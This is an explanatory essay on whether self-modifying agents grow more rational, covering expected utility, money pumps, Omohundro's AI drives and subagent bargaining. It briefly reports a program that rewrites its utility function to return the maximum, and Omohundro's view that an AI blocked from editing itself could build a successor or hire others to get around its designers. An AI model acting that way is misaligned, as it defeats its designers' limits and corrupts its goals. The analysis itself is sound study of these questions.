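# Does self-modification make an agent steadily more rational?

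## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its own beliefs, goals, decision rule or machinery, including building a successor to replace itself. A person can do a little of this through training and habit, while a computer program that can write to its own code could do a great deal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would have an incentive to remove its own irrationalities. His claim is about where self-modification leads, and it leaves open whether every change along the way makes the agent more rational.

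A hypothetical program trades fruit. It prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This loop comes from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The program owns one apple and 100 coins. It likes coins, but it will always pay one coin to swap a fruit for another that it prefers. It can also read and edit its own preferences. What will it do?

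Most people first guess that the trader will delete the loop. That is roughly right, but the trader's own preferences are a poor guide to which edit it should make.

### Expected utility

The usual standard of rationality is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. A rational agent, by this standard, has coherent beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

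The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example about holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She would be just as happy with Bangkok as with a lottery that gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. A ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so she should choose it over a certain trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff were 70%, she should choose Bangkok. The utilities given to Amsterdam and Cardiff are arbitrary, as long as Cardiff's is higher. If they were 1 and 5, Bangkok's would be 4 and she would make the same choices.

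Why should anyone's preferences have this shape? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that starts from preferences alone, with no utilities in sight. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and it uses four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
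- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third option.

The preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its choices match the ones that calculation would give.

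Independence rules out preferences that many people have. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people who see the conflict still don't want to change their answers. Some philosophers also dispute completeness, denying that rationality requires anyone to rank every pair of options.

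The fruit trader's preferences are not transitive, so no utility function describes them. That alone gives the trader no reason to worry. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about exploitation or losing what one values. The link between intransitive preferences and such losses comes from a separate argument.

### The money pump

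A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less of what it values and nothing in return. The trader starts with its apple. A seller offers a quince for the apple and one coin, and the trader accepts. The seller then offers a pear for the quince and one coin, then an apple for the pear and one coin. The trader accepts both. It now has the apple it began with and 97 coins. After 33 such rounds it has the apple and one coin.

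A trader that looks ahead escapes this version. Suppose it knows that exactly three offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last. At the last offer, it would swap the pear for an apple. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with an apple, and it would rather keep the quince. So it accepts the first offer, declines the second, and finishes with a quince for one coin, which it prefers to what it started with.

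Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a version that also catches the far-sighted agent. The seller first offers to end the dealing if the trader pays one coin and keeps the apple. If the trader refuses, the seller offers a free swap of the apple for a pear, and if it refuses that, a free swap of the apple for a quince. The trader again reasons backwards. It would take the quince at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between pear and quince, and it would take the pear. The first offer is therefore a choice between the apple less one coin and a pear, and the trader prefers the apple, even with the coin gone. It pays a coin for something it already owned and could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

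Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational, but he does not claim that such traps are likely or that an agent would find non-circular preferences useful. Both questions matter a good deal to an agent deciding whether an edit is worth making.

### One step of self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) treat self-modification as part of ordinary action. At each moment, the agent chooses an action in the world together with the policy it will follow from then on. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's history to its next action. If the agent chooses the same policy again, it has not modified itself.

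Stripped down, the step looks like this. Let P₀ be the agent's present probabilities and U₀ its present utilities. Let m stand for a possible change to itself, with "no change" among the possibilities, and h for a way the future might go. The agent makes the change with the highest value of

EU₀(m) = Σ P₀(h | m) × U₀(h), summed over every h.

The term P₀(h | m) has to include the agent's forecast of how its modified self would behave. The modified agent may have new probabilities P₁ and new utilities U₁, but neither appears in the sum, because the agent evaluates the change using its current probabilities and utilities.

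Everitt and colleagues call an agent built this way "realistic", and contrast it with one that scores each future by the utility function it will have by then. If a chess program of the second kind finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function, its best option is to replace "win games" with a function that returns the maximum whatever happens. A realistic chess program leaves the bug alone, because it scores futures by its current utility function, and a successor that gets maximum utility from any position would win fewer games. Other designs use the same rule. The self-rewriting program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) changes its code only after proving that the change is useful, and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's condition that a rewrite of the utility function must be useful "according to the present utility function".

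Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original beliefs and utilities, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by them. The theorem doesn't show that self-modification repairs flaws, because the agent's policy is optimal from the start and the proof takes its beliefs as given, whether true or false.

The fruit trader is in a more awkward position, because it has no U₀ to put into the formula. It can still compare outcomes two at a time. Suppose it is about to meet Gustafsson's seller, knows exactly what the seller will offer, and can first reverse one of its three preferences at no cost. Running the backward reasoning again for each edit gives these results:

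| Edit | What the trader ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | Apple, less one coin |
| Now prefers apple to quince | Apple |
| Now prefers pear to apple | Pear |
| Now prefers quince to pear | Quince |

The trader would make the apple-over-quince edit if it were the only one available, and would save a coin. It would refuse the pear-over-apple edit if that were the only one available, because it currently prefers an apple less one coin to a pear. Refusing would leave it exploitable, but would be the right choice by its current preferences. If all three edits were available, its preferences among them would also form a loop: it would prefer the quince edit to the apple edit, the pear edit to the quince edit, and the apple edit to the pear edit.

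Gustafsson discusses a rule for choosing from a loop like this. It discards an option if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. Here the rule discards only the option of making no edit. So the trader has a reason to reform, but its preferences don't determine what it should become. Whatever breaks the tie, perhaps the order in which it considers the edits, will determine whether its successor loves apples, pears or quinces. The blogger niplav compared methods for turning inconsistent preferences into consistent ones and found that two of the criteria one might want such a method to meet are incompatible.

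### Four claims that often run together

"Agents that can change themselves become rational" could mean any of these:

- The incentive claim: an irrational agent has some reason, by its own lights, to reform.
- The tendency claim: such agents do, by and large, reform.
- The monotone claim: every change leaves the agent at least as rational as before.
- The full-rationality claim: the process ends with an agent that has no irrationality left.

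An incentive to change doesn't guarantee that an agent will change. AI Impacts, in a page written mainly by Katja Grace, lists what else must be true. The agent must be able to detect the fault, which is easy with three fruits but harder with a thousand goods, where any of 166 million trios could contain a loop. The realistic chance of loss must be big enough to make the problem a priority. If the fruit trader has one chance in a thousand of meeting a seller who would take all 100 coins, its expected loss is a tenth of a coin, so an edit that costs a whole coin isn't worth making. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change. Grace notes that it might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that are each good. Finally, the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace concludes that a pressure towards coherence exists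 but may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

An agent that tends to reform can still become less rational at some steps. Besharov (2004) argues in *Second-Best Considerations in Correcting Cognitive Biases* that people's biases can offset each other, so someone who knows of only some of their biases may help or hurt themselves by correcting all the ones they know of. For example, a man who puts off hard work may get started only because he overrates his chances. If he corrects only his overconfidence, he does nothing. The monotone claim also doesn't imply the tendency claim, because an agent that never edits itself satisfies the monotone claim without tending to reform.

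Even if the incentive, the tendency and the monotone claim all hold, full rationality does not follow. Omohundro's incentive applies only when a repair does not take too many resources. An agent could therefore make every worthwhile repair, never get worse, and then stop with its other faults intact. It would satisfy all three claims without becoming fully rational. Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) describes another way to fall short, in which the agent never stops improving. Krueger offers an analogy with counting, where you can keep adding one to a finite number forever and never reach infinity. He suspects that self-improvement has similar limits, so that an agent can reach some levels of rationality only if it starts high enough. This is only an analogy, but it is enough to show that steady improvement does not imply full rationality.

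### More rational in what respect?

Krueger doubts that rationality has only one dimension, which is a problem particularly for the claim that rationality increases steadily. If it has several dimensions, "more rational" is a partial ordering. One agent is more rational than another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If each is better in a different respect, neither is more rational than the other.

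Suppose the fruit trader removes the loop in its preferences and now prefers apple to pear and pear to quince, but the new code overwrites part of its weather table. It now gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and a dry day a probability of 0.5. A bookmaker sells it one ticket for 0.7 coins that pays one coin if it rains, and another for 0.5 coins that pays one coin if it stays dry. The trader has paid 1.2 coins and will get back exactly one, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The edit improved the trader's preferences but damaged its beliefs. One could compare the two faults by counting the coins each would cost the trader, but the answer depends on whether the next visitor sells fruit or takes bets, which is a fact about the trader's surroundings rather than its reasoning.

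Even for beliefs alone, the ordering is unreliable. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued that any incoherent set of probabilities can be moved slightly towards coherence in at least one way that is guaranteed to make it both more accurate and less exploitable. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks her argument needs a small amendment. But an agent may change its probabilities in some other way, even when it follows Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, points out that this rule can leave an incoherent agent less coherent than it was.

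Updating on evidence can enlarge an inconsistency in an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.15 to a test coming back positive, 0.1 to "positive and ill" and 0.1 to "positive and healthy". The last two should add up to 0.15 but add up to 0.2, a discrepancy of 0.05. When the test comes back positive, the agent divides each 0.1 by 0.15, as the updating rule requires. It now gives probability 2/3 to being ill and 2/3 to being healthy, which add up to 4/3 instead of 1, a discrepancy of 1/3. If the test had come back negative, and the agent's beliefs about that case had been coherent, the same rule would have left it with coherent beliefs about its health.

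## The case that partly rational agents make themselves more rational

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case that agents would correct their own irrationality. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could redesign itself when he wrote *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He argued that such software would be predictable, because systems that improve themselves converge on one architecture, which comes from von Neumann's work on economics. A system would end up choosing by expected utility whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or the product of simulated evolution.

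The argument is that an agent with goals gains by improving itself, because a better agent does better at everything it tries afterwards. Departures from maximizing expected utility use up resources and bring the agent nothing it values. So an agent that can examine and change itself has a reason to remove them, as long as the repair takes fewer resources than it saves.

### Why improve at all?

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a chess-playing robot that has reason to improve itself, even though nobody has told it to. It takes whatever actions make its goals more likely to be achieved, and improving itself makes every later action more effective, as Omohundro explained in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007).

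Suppose a chess program has time for 1,000 more games and wins 60% of them. It could give up 50 games' worth of time to rewrite its search routine, and would then win 70% of the rest. It can expect 600 wins without the rewrite and 950 × 0.7 = 665 with it. With time for only 100 more games, the rewrite would cut the expected wins from 60 to 35. The break-even point is 350 games left. So the incentive depends on how much time the agent has left, and Omohundro was thinking of agents with a lot of it.

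He doubted that designers could block the incentive for long. A program that cannot edit its own code might build a second program with the new design, hire someone else to take the actions it wants, or run improved code on a layer above the old code.

Changes to the program last, so a rewrite that subtly altered its goals by mistake would affect everything it did from then on. Omohundro therefore expected these systems to study themselves and work out exactly what their goals are before editing anything. He also expected them to protect their utility functions, except in a few unusual cases where changing one is beneficial. The chess program shows how much caution this could require. If it sees a one-in-ten chance that its successor will lose interest in chess and win nothing, its expected wins after the rewrite fall from 665 to 598.5, slightly fewer than if it left itself unchanged.

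In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) challenges Omohundro, starting from the same worry. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successor, and that self-improvement is therefore less likely than most people assume. The objection is strongest when the change is large and the agent can't tell in advance what its successor will want. It is much weaker against a small repair whose effects the agent can check, such as removing a loop in its preferences among three fruits.

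### What irrationality costs

An AI system produced by a complicated process has no obvious reason to obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro said it was a much stronger argument to show that breaking them leaves a system worse off.

He defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. These resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Any computation or physical work requires them, and having more of them helps with almost any goal.

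Circular preferences like the fruit trader's make an agent vulnerable even when it knows exactly how each choice will turn out. When it knows only the odds, as at a roulette table, or has to estimate them, as at a horse race, it can also be vulnerable to a Dutch book, like the trader's two weather tickets. Omohundro considered the uncertain cases much more important because most real decisions resemble the horse race. His theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

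People still dispute how widely that theorem applies. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that every agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk pursuing a strategy dominated by another available one. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have also criticised Omohundro's argument. These disputes are mostly about where reform should end. An agent that keeps paying to travel in a circle, and values what it pays, can still gain by stopping, whether or not it should become a full expected-utility maximiser.

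### Faults that nobody has exploited yet

When Omohundro was young, his family had a car with a shiny bumper. A male bird mistook his reflection in the bumper for a rival and flew at it to drive it away. The reflection flew at him too, and they met beak to beak. The bird kept this up for hours and came back every day for a month.

If the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, evolution would probably have removed this fault, because males that ignored the bumpers would have left more offspring. But evolution removes irrationality only in situations that come up. Omohundro explains human irrationality the same way, saying that people are very rational in situations that were common during their evolution and much less so elsewhere.

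Markets have the same limitation. Anyone who spots a trader's circular preferences has an incentive to take its money, which pushes the trader towards more rational behaviour. But there is no such pressure if no competitor is exploiting the trader's faults, however bad they are.

A program that can read its own code doesn't have to suffer a loss to discover that it would choose irrationally. It can work out what it would do in situations it has never met, find the ones in which it would lose something and gain nothing, and change itself before they arise. This is why Omohundro thought that the rational agent of economics would describe self-improving machines well, even though it describes people poorly.

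He said that such a system would consider every possible vulnerability. No real agent could consider them all, so it would have to search first where it expected the largest losses. A self-inspecting agent would therefore also leave some faults uncorrected. Evolution leaves faults that only appear in situations that have not happened yet, while a self-inspecting agent would leave those that appear in situations it failed to imagine or wrongly thought unlikely.

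### Rationality on a budget

Omohundro's early talks describe full rationality as the limit of the process, and his later work explains why real agents fall short of it. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), he counts the steps needed to compute the best action in the most straightforward way. For an agent that lives for N moments, with S possible sensations and A possible actions at each, the number of steps grows roughly as

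N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ.

An agent with only two sensations and two actions needs about 10 million steps to plan a life of ten moments. It needs about 22 trillion for twenty moments and about 6 × 10³¹ for fifty. Cleverer methods can need fewer steps in particular environments, but in most environments the agent has to approximate.

In 2012 Omohundro defined "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate the fully rational action as well as their computing resources allow. He describes how their design changes as those resources grow. The simplest ones respond directly to what they sense. With more computation they begin to learn, then to remember particular episodes, then to deliberate. Later they reason about their own reasoning, then redesign themselves, and finally become fully rational.

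A simple design can be a good one. On a small grid with food in the middle, a creature that senses which side of the food it is on and steps towards it may already do as well as any creature could. Extra machinery for planning would only use energy.

The same reasoning applies to repairs. Finding a fault takes computation that the agent could use for something else. Omohundro had already argued in 2007 that an agent should divide its resources among tasks so that adding a little more to any of them would bring the same gain in expected utility. If the fruit trader could save two coins by spending an hour looking for loops in its preferences, or earn five by spending that hour on better weather forecasts, it should work on the forecasts. It should also limit how long it spends deciding what to think about, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

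Omohundro's own reasoning counts against the full-rationality claim for any agent whose computing power is small compared with the world it lives in. More computing power would make more repairs worthwhile, and he expected weaker systems to seek more resources for this sort of reason. But at some point further repairs would still use more resources than they saved.

### Can any behaviour be irrational?

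So far the argument has assumed that an agent can waste resources by its own standards. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that behaviour alone can never prove this, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace's reply to him, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), illustrates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground. Let h be the entire history of the world so far, and let a be an action. The creature's utility function could be

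U(h, a) = 1 if the creature in fact does a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Under this function, the creature wants only to twitch as it does, so every twitch is right and it never loses anything it wants.

We can excuse a money pump in the same way. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where she started, but she wasn't exploited, because she wanted to visit Paris. Perhaps the fruit trader likewise wanted to hold a quince, then a pear, then an apple, and thought three coins a fair price for the experience.

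Shah concludes that knowing an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us that it will pursue goals in any recognisable way. If every possible agent already counts as an expected-utility maximiser, then Omohundro's claim that agents converge on maximising expected utility predicts nothing.

Grace answers that the important question is which behaviours coherence makes more or less likely, whereas the objection is about which ones it logically rules out. A pressure can change which behaviours are common without making any impossible. She also argues that coherence concerns an agent's internal preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits everything an agent does, but the agent may not actually have that function.

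Her example is Assistant-Bot, which shops for its owner. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

Assistant-Bot now pays $6 a week for evenings only. It could have kept the ordinary $5 membership, gone only in the evenings, and saved $52 a year. When it upgraded to the $7 membership, it treated the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week, but it then gave them up for a $1 discount. No single value fits both choices. If the classes were worth $3 a week to it, it should have refused the discount, and if they were worth 50 cents, it should have kept the ordinary membership.

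Shah's construction can still explain these purchases. Perhaps Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things, or enjoys talking to the sales bot. If so, it has nothing to fix. But suppose it really wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, and it weighs these wants differently in different comparisons. Then its way of choosing gives away money for nothing, and because it prefers to keep the money, it has a reason to change how it chooses. The two bots have made identical purchases so far, but they are likely to behave differently once the second one has examined itself.

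One difficulty is saying what a preference is, if it isn't a pattern in behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, and the other are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second couple are more likely to drive off eventually. The comparison makes it plausible that there are facts about an agent's internal state that its behaviour so far doesn't reveal. It doesn't explain how to find them in a machine, and Grace admits that she has no exact definition of a preference. Her tentative test is whether something inside the agent tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This test still relies on behaviour, but on what the agent would do in many situations rather than what it did in one.

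Grace grants that Shah may have meant only that a coherent agent without recognisable goals is logically possible, and she agrees with that. Her incentive argument also has to start with an agent that already cares about something, at least weakly. A robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors loses nothing by its own standards, so it has no reason to make itself more rational.

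### Three routes to coherence

Grace lists three ways in which an incentive for coherence could have an effect. An agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce it may have reason to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones. She works through only the first and expects the other two to be similar.

Omohundro illustrates the makers' motive with Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, which needs two interceptors, at $50,000 each, to stop one missile. Many incoming missiles are cheap and inaccurate, so the system has to decide which to ignore. Suppose only property is at risk and interception always works. A missile with a 1% chance of destroying a $4 million building threatens an expected $40,000 of damage, which is less than the $100,000 cost of stopping it. At a 5% chance, the expected damage is $200,000,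 and the system should fire. A controller that fired at the first missile and ignored the second could prevent $160,000 more expected damage for the same money by switching targets. Its designers would want to fix that whether or not the controller could fix itself.

Makers can also have reasons to change an agent that the agent itself lacks. Grace imagines an AI that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays. If it values red balls more on Tuesdays, it is coherent and has no reason to change. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money, which gives the owner a reason to change the AI.

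Competition can make a population more coherent without making any member more coherent. The bird could have kept attacking the bumper all his life while more sensible birds replaced his descendants. Makers and competition both give us reason to expect coherent agents in the world, but only an agent's own reform is self-modification, so evidence for the other two routes doesn't show that an agent would edit itself.

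### How strong is the push?

Grace doubts that the incentive is strong, partly because it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She notes that people are still stubbornly incoherent about the Allais paradox.

Omohundro would answer that humans can't rewrite themselves, and that evolution had little reason to prepare them for lottery tickets. Grace is also careful with the comparison, since computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time to achieve through biological and cultural evolution. The strength of the pressure towards coherence depends on how hard it is for an agent to reform itself, which depends on its machinery. Human evolution may also have favoured some apparent incoherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. The human record therefore shows that the pressure can be weak in creatures like us, but it provides rather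 little evidence about a program with access to its own source code.

The tendency claim is most plausible for an agent that has a long future, can edit itself easily, and has faults that regularly cause it losses. Even then, the argument shows only that the agent is under some pressure to become more rational, not how strong that pressure is. Omohundro's claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" is much more confident than this argument justifies.

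Grace raises her other, deeper reservation in a footnote. She isn't sure that an incoherent creature should want to reform, judged by its own preferences. Assistant-Bot prefers money to nothing, so it can tell that something has gone wrong, but it also approved of every purchase at the time. It isn't clear why that one preference should overrule the ones behind the purchases. Grace sets the question aside and assumes that the usual argument works. She guesses that such creatures often do want to reform in practice.

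The claim that partly rational agents have an incentive to make themselves more rational seems a reasonable guess for mild cases, where most of an agent's preferences agree and a few cause trouble. In such a case, Assistant-Bot can compare the two outcomes directly, and one uses fewer resources and is no worse. The claim is much less secure for an agent whose preferences conflict everywhere, because the standard it uses to judge the repair may itself be faulty.

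### Whether each step is a step up

Omohundro's theorem describes an agent with no vulnerabilities left. It doesn't follow that an agent with fewer vulnerabilities is closer to rational, or that removing one leaves the others unchanged. He attributes much irrationality to conflicts between sub-parts that are each rational on their own, and repairing one sub-part could easily affect the rest.

Grace hypothesizes that a reformed agent will resemble the old one but have less internal conflict. It is unlikely to develop unrelated desires. If it used to be indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen, it will probably come to value a red ball at about twelve. Before the reform, a trader could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy the ball back for ten, gaining five blue balls. Once the agent settles on one value, this no longer works.

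An agent that swapped its muddled wishes about balls for a single clear wish to ride a dolphin would be more coherent. But if its world were full of balls and it couldn't reach any dolphins, it might also be much less effective at pursuing its goals, and the old agent would have considered the change a disaster. Grace thinks such changes are rare, but her claim is about what reform generally does, so even if she is right, some individual steps could still make an agent worse.

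In Omohundro's work on limited computation, the best program for a large computer is at least as good as the best program for a small one, because it can leave the extra capacity unused. But his formal definition of a rationally shaped system has a fully rational designer choose the best program for each size of computer. An agent that redesigns itself has to choose its next program using its current beliefs and judgement, including any faults it hasn't yet found.

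## How rational parts could make a rational whole

Faulty judgement may be less of an obstacle to an agent redesigning itself if its irrationality comes from a conflict between what Omohundro called "local rationalities", sub-parts that each reason well. The agent then already has much of the judgement it needs, and mainly has to get those sub-parts to agree.

One of his examples of conflicting goals is a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. Suppose it has one sub-part whose only goal is to win at chess and another whose only goal is to win at checkers. Even if each chooses well by its own standard, the program could waste time moving memory from chess to checkers and back, depending on which sub-part was in control.

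Omohundro expected two changes to reduce this kind of waste. The program would make its goals explicit, because its later versions will also modify themselves, and their changes might not serve its present goals if those goals are unclear. It would also apply his rule for balancing resources to its own parts, and he thought this would be one of the first things a self-improving system did.

In his Stanford talk, Omohundro explains the balancing with two programs that share a fixed amount of space and should finish as quickly as possible. Suppose the first takes 16/x seconds with x megabytes, the second takes 36/y seconds with y megabytes, and they share 10 megabytes. An even split gives a total of 3.2 + 7.2 = 10.4 seconds. Giving 4 megabytes to the first and 6 to the second gives 4 + 6 = 10 seconds, the lowest possible total. At that point, a little more space would speed up either program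 at the same rate, one second per megabyte, so moving space between them would not reduce the total.

This works because both programs serve a single goal, a short total time, but the chess and checkers parts have no common measure. The balancing principle doesn't determine how many checkers wins are worth one chess win. That has to be settled first, and the parts could try to settle it by voting or bargaining.

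### A loop made by consistent voters

Voting can create the problem it was supposed to solve. Imagine that the fruit trader is really a committee of three sub-parts, which vote on every trade and rank the fruits like this:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Pear | Quince |
| Second | Pear | Quince | Apple |
| Third | Quince | Apple | Pear |

Each member's ranking is consistent. But the first and third members prefer an apple to a pear, the first and second prefer a pear to a quince, and the second and third prefer a quince to an apple. The committee's majority preferences therefore form the same loop that made the trader exploitable. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in the 18th century.

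Thinking of the trader as a committee helps show which of its three preferences to reverse, which the loop alone left open. Suppose the committee is about to meet Gustafsson's seller, and every member cares more about which fruit it gets than about one coin. If nothing changes, they will end up with the same apple and one coin fewer. If they agree in advance never to swap an apple for a quince, they will keep both the apple and the coin, and all three will be better off. This is the only edit that everyone would support, because the first and third members would oppose the edit that ends with a pear, and the first would oppose the one that ends with a quince.

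This also partly answers Grace's worry about why one of an agent's preferences should overrule the others. The members only have to notice that the present arrangement costs all of them a coin, without deciding which of the committee's votes was a mistake. But the edit they choose still depends on where they start. If they had owned a pear and met a seller with the corresponding offers, they would have agreed to keep the pear.

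### A bargain between vetoes

Requiring everyone's support has its own cost. Suppose the chess and checkers parts can each veto any change to the program, and two kinds of upgrade turn up equally often. One kind brings three extra chess wins and costs one checkers win. The other brings three extra checkers wins and costs one chess win. If each part vetoes whatever harms it, the program never accepts an upgrade and neither part gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept both kinds, each part can expect

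½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1

extra win per upgrade.

The program now acts as if it were maximising the total number of wins, since each upgrade adds two to the total. By the same rule, it would reject an upgrade that gained one chess win but lost three checkers wins. Rejecting it would be in each part's interest, because accepting such upgrades along with their mirror images would lose each part an average of one win per upgrade.

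Counting both kinds of win equally suits this case because the case is symmetrical. If four upgrades in five favoured chess instead, and the program accepted everything, the chess part would gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 wins per upgrade offered, while the checkers part would lose 0.2 and so refuse the deal. The two parts could still agree to toss a coin over each chess upgrade and accept about half of them. The chess part could then expect to gain one win per upgrade offered, and the checkers part 0.2.

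In general, if the parts have the same beliefs and can toss coins, any deal that can't be made better for one part without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the coin-toss deal, a checkers win counts three times as much as a chess win. A chess upgrade is then worth 3 − 3 = 0, so the program can take some and leave others. The bargain determines these weights, because utilities have no natural unit and the parts' preferences alone therefore can't fix them.

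### Two friends and a pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell use a bargain of this kind to retract an argument Wentworth had made four years earlier. He had claimed in *Why Subagents?* that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit without itself maximising any utility function, and had therefore suggested a committee of sub-parts as a natural alternative to the single utility-maximiser. Nate Soares objected that the traders would sign contracts with one another until the market did act as one maximiser, and he later wrote up the debate as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

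In the post's example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They get three chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

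No utility function describes the pair's preferences. If we treated each stand-off as a tie, mushroom would be as good as anchovy, and anchovy as good as pepperoni. Mushroom would then be as good as pepperoni, which both of them deny.

So they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John will allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David will allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

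To see what this does, suppose they start with cheese and every offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. There are 125 possible sequences of three offers. This is how many of them end with each pizza:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give up a veto | John gives up his, David's depends on a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 37 | 35 |
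| Anchovy | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simple contract changes how often they get anchovy, and they disagree about anchovy. With other offers this could leave one of them worse off, so Wentworth and Lorell add a lottery, held when the contract is signed. The last column shows averages over a lottery in which David gives up his veto with probability 7/9. Anchovy is as likely as it was before the contract. The only difference is that six sequences in 125 now end with pepperoni instead of mushroom, a change they both want.

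The same argument applies again whenever the pair prefer one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. In each such case, they may gain from a further contract. Once no such cases remain, the options fall into tiers, and numbering the tiers from the bottom gives a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a gap of this kind always leaves room for a strict improvement, but whether it does depends on the starting point. Suppose John and David already have a mushroom pizza. They would accept pepperoni or sausage anyway, so giving up the vetoes makes neither more likely. The only change is that they end up with anchovy instead of mushroom in 19 of the 125 sequences. John would refuse to sign, and a lottery wouldn't help, because under the old rules they would never have had an anchovy pizza for David to give up.

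The main dispute is about which agents resemble John and David. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems against the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences must follow strategies that are worse by its own standards than others available to it. John and David lose out because their trading rule is to refuse any swap that either of them dislikes. A single agent may be unable to rank anchovy against mushroom without having sub-parts that can veto a swap, and it can follow a better rule without filling the gap. The argument from contracts is therefore much stronger for an agent that has sub-parts with vetoes.

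### What keeps a bargain together

Suppose the chess and checkers parts have agreed to accept every upgrade, and a chess upgrade arrives that would lose the checkers part a win. The agreement holds only if the checkers part has a reason not to use its veto.

The checkers part might hold back to keep the agreement alive. Suppose that after one broken promise, both parts go back to vetoing everything for good. By keeping its promise, the checkers part gives up one win now and gains an average of one win from each later upgrade. If there is always a probability d that another upgrade will follow, those later upgrades are worth d/(1 − d) wins, which makes up for the lost win only if d is at least a half. The agreement therefore fails when the program is unlikely to get many more upgrades.

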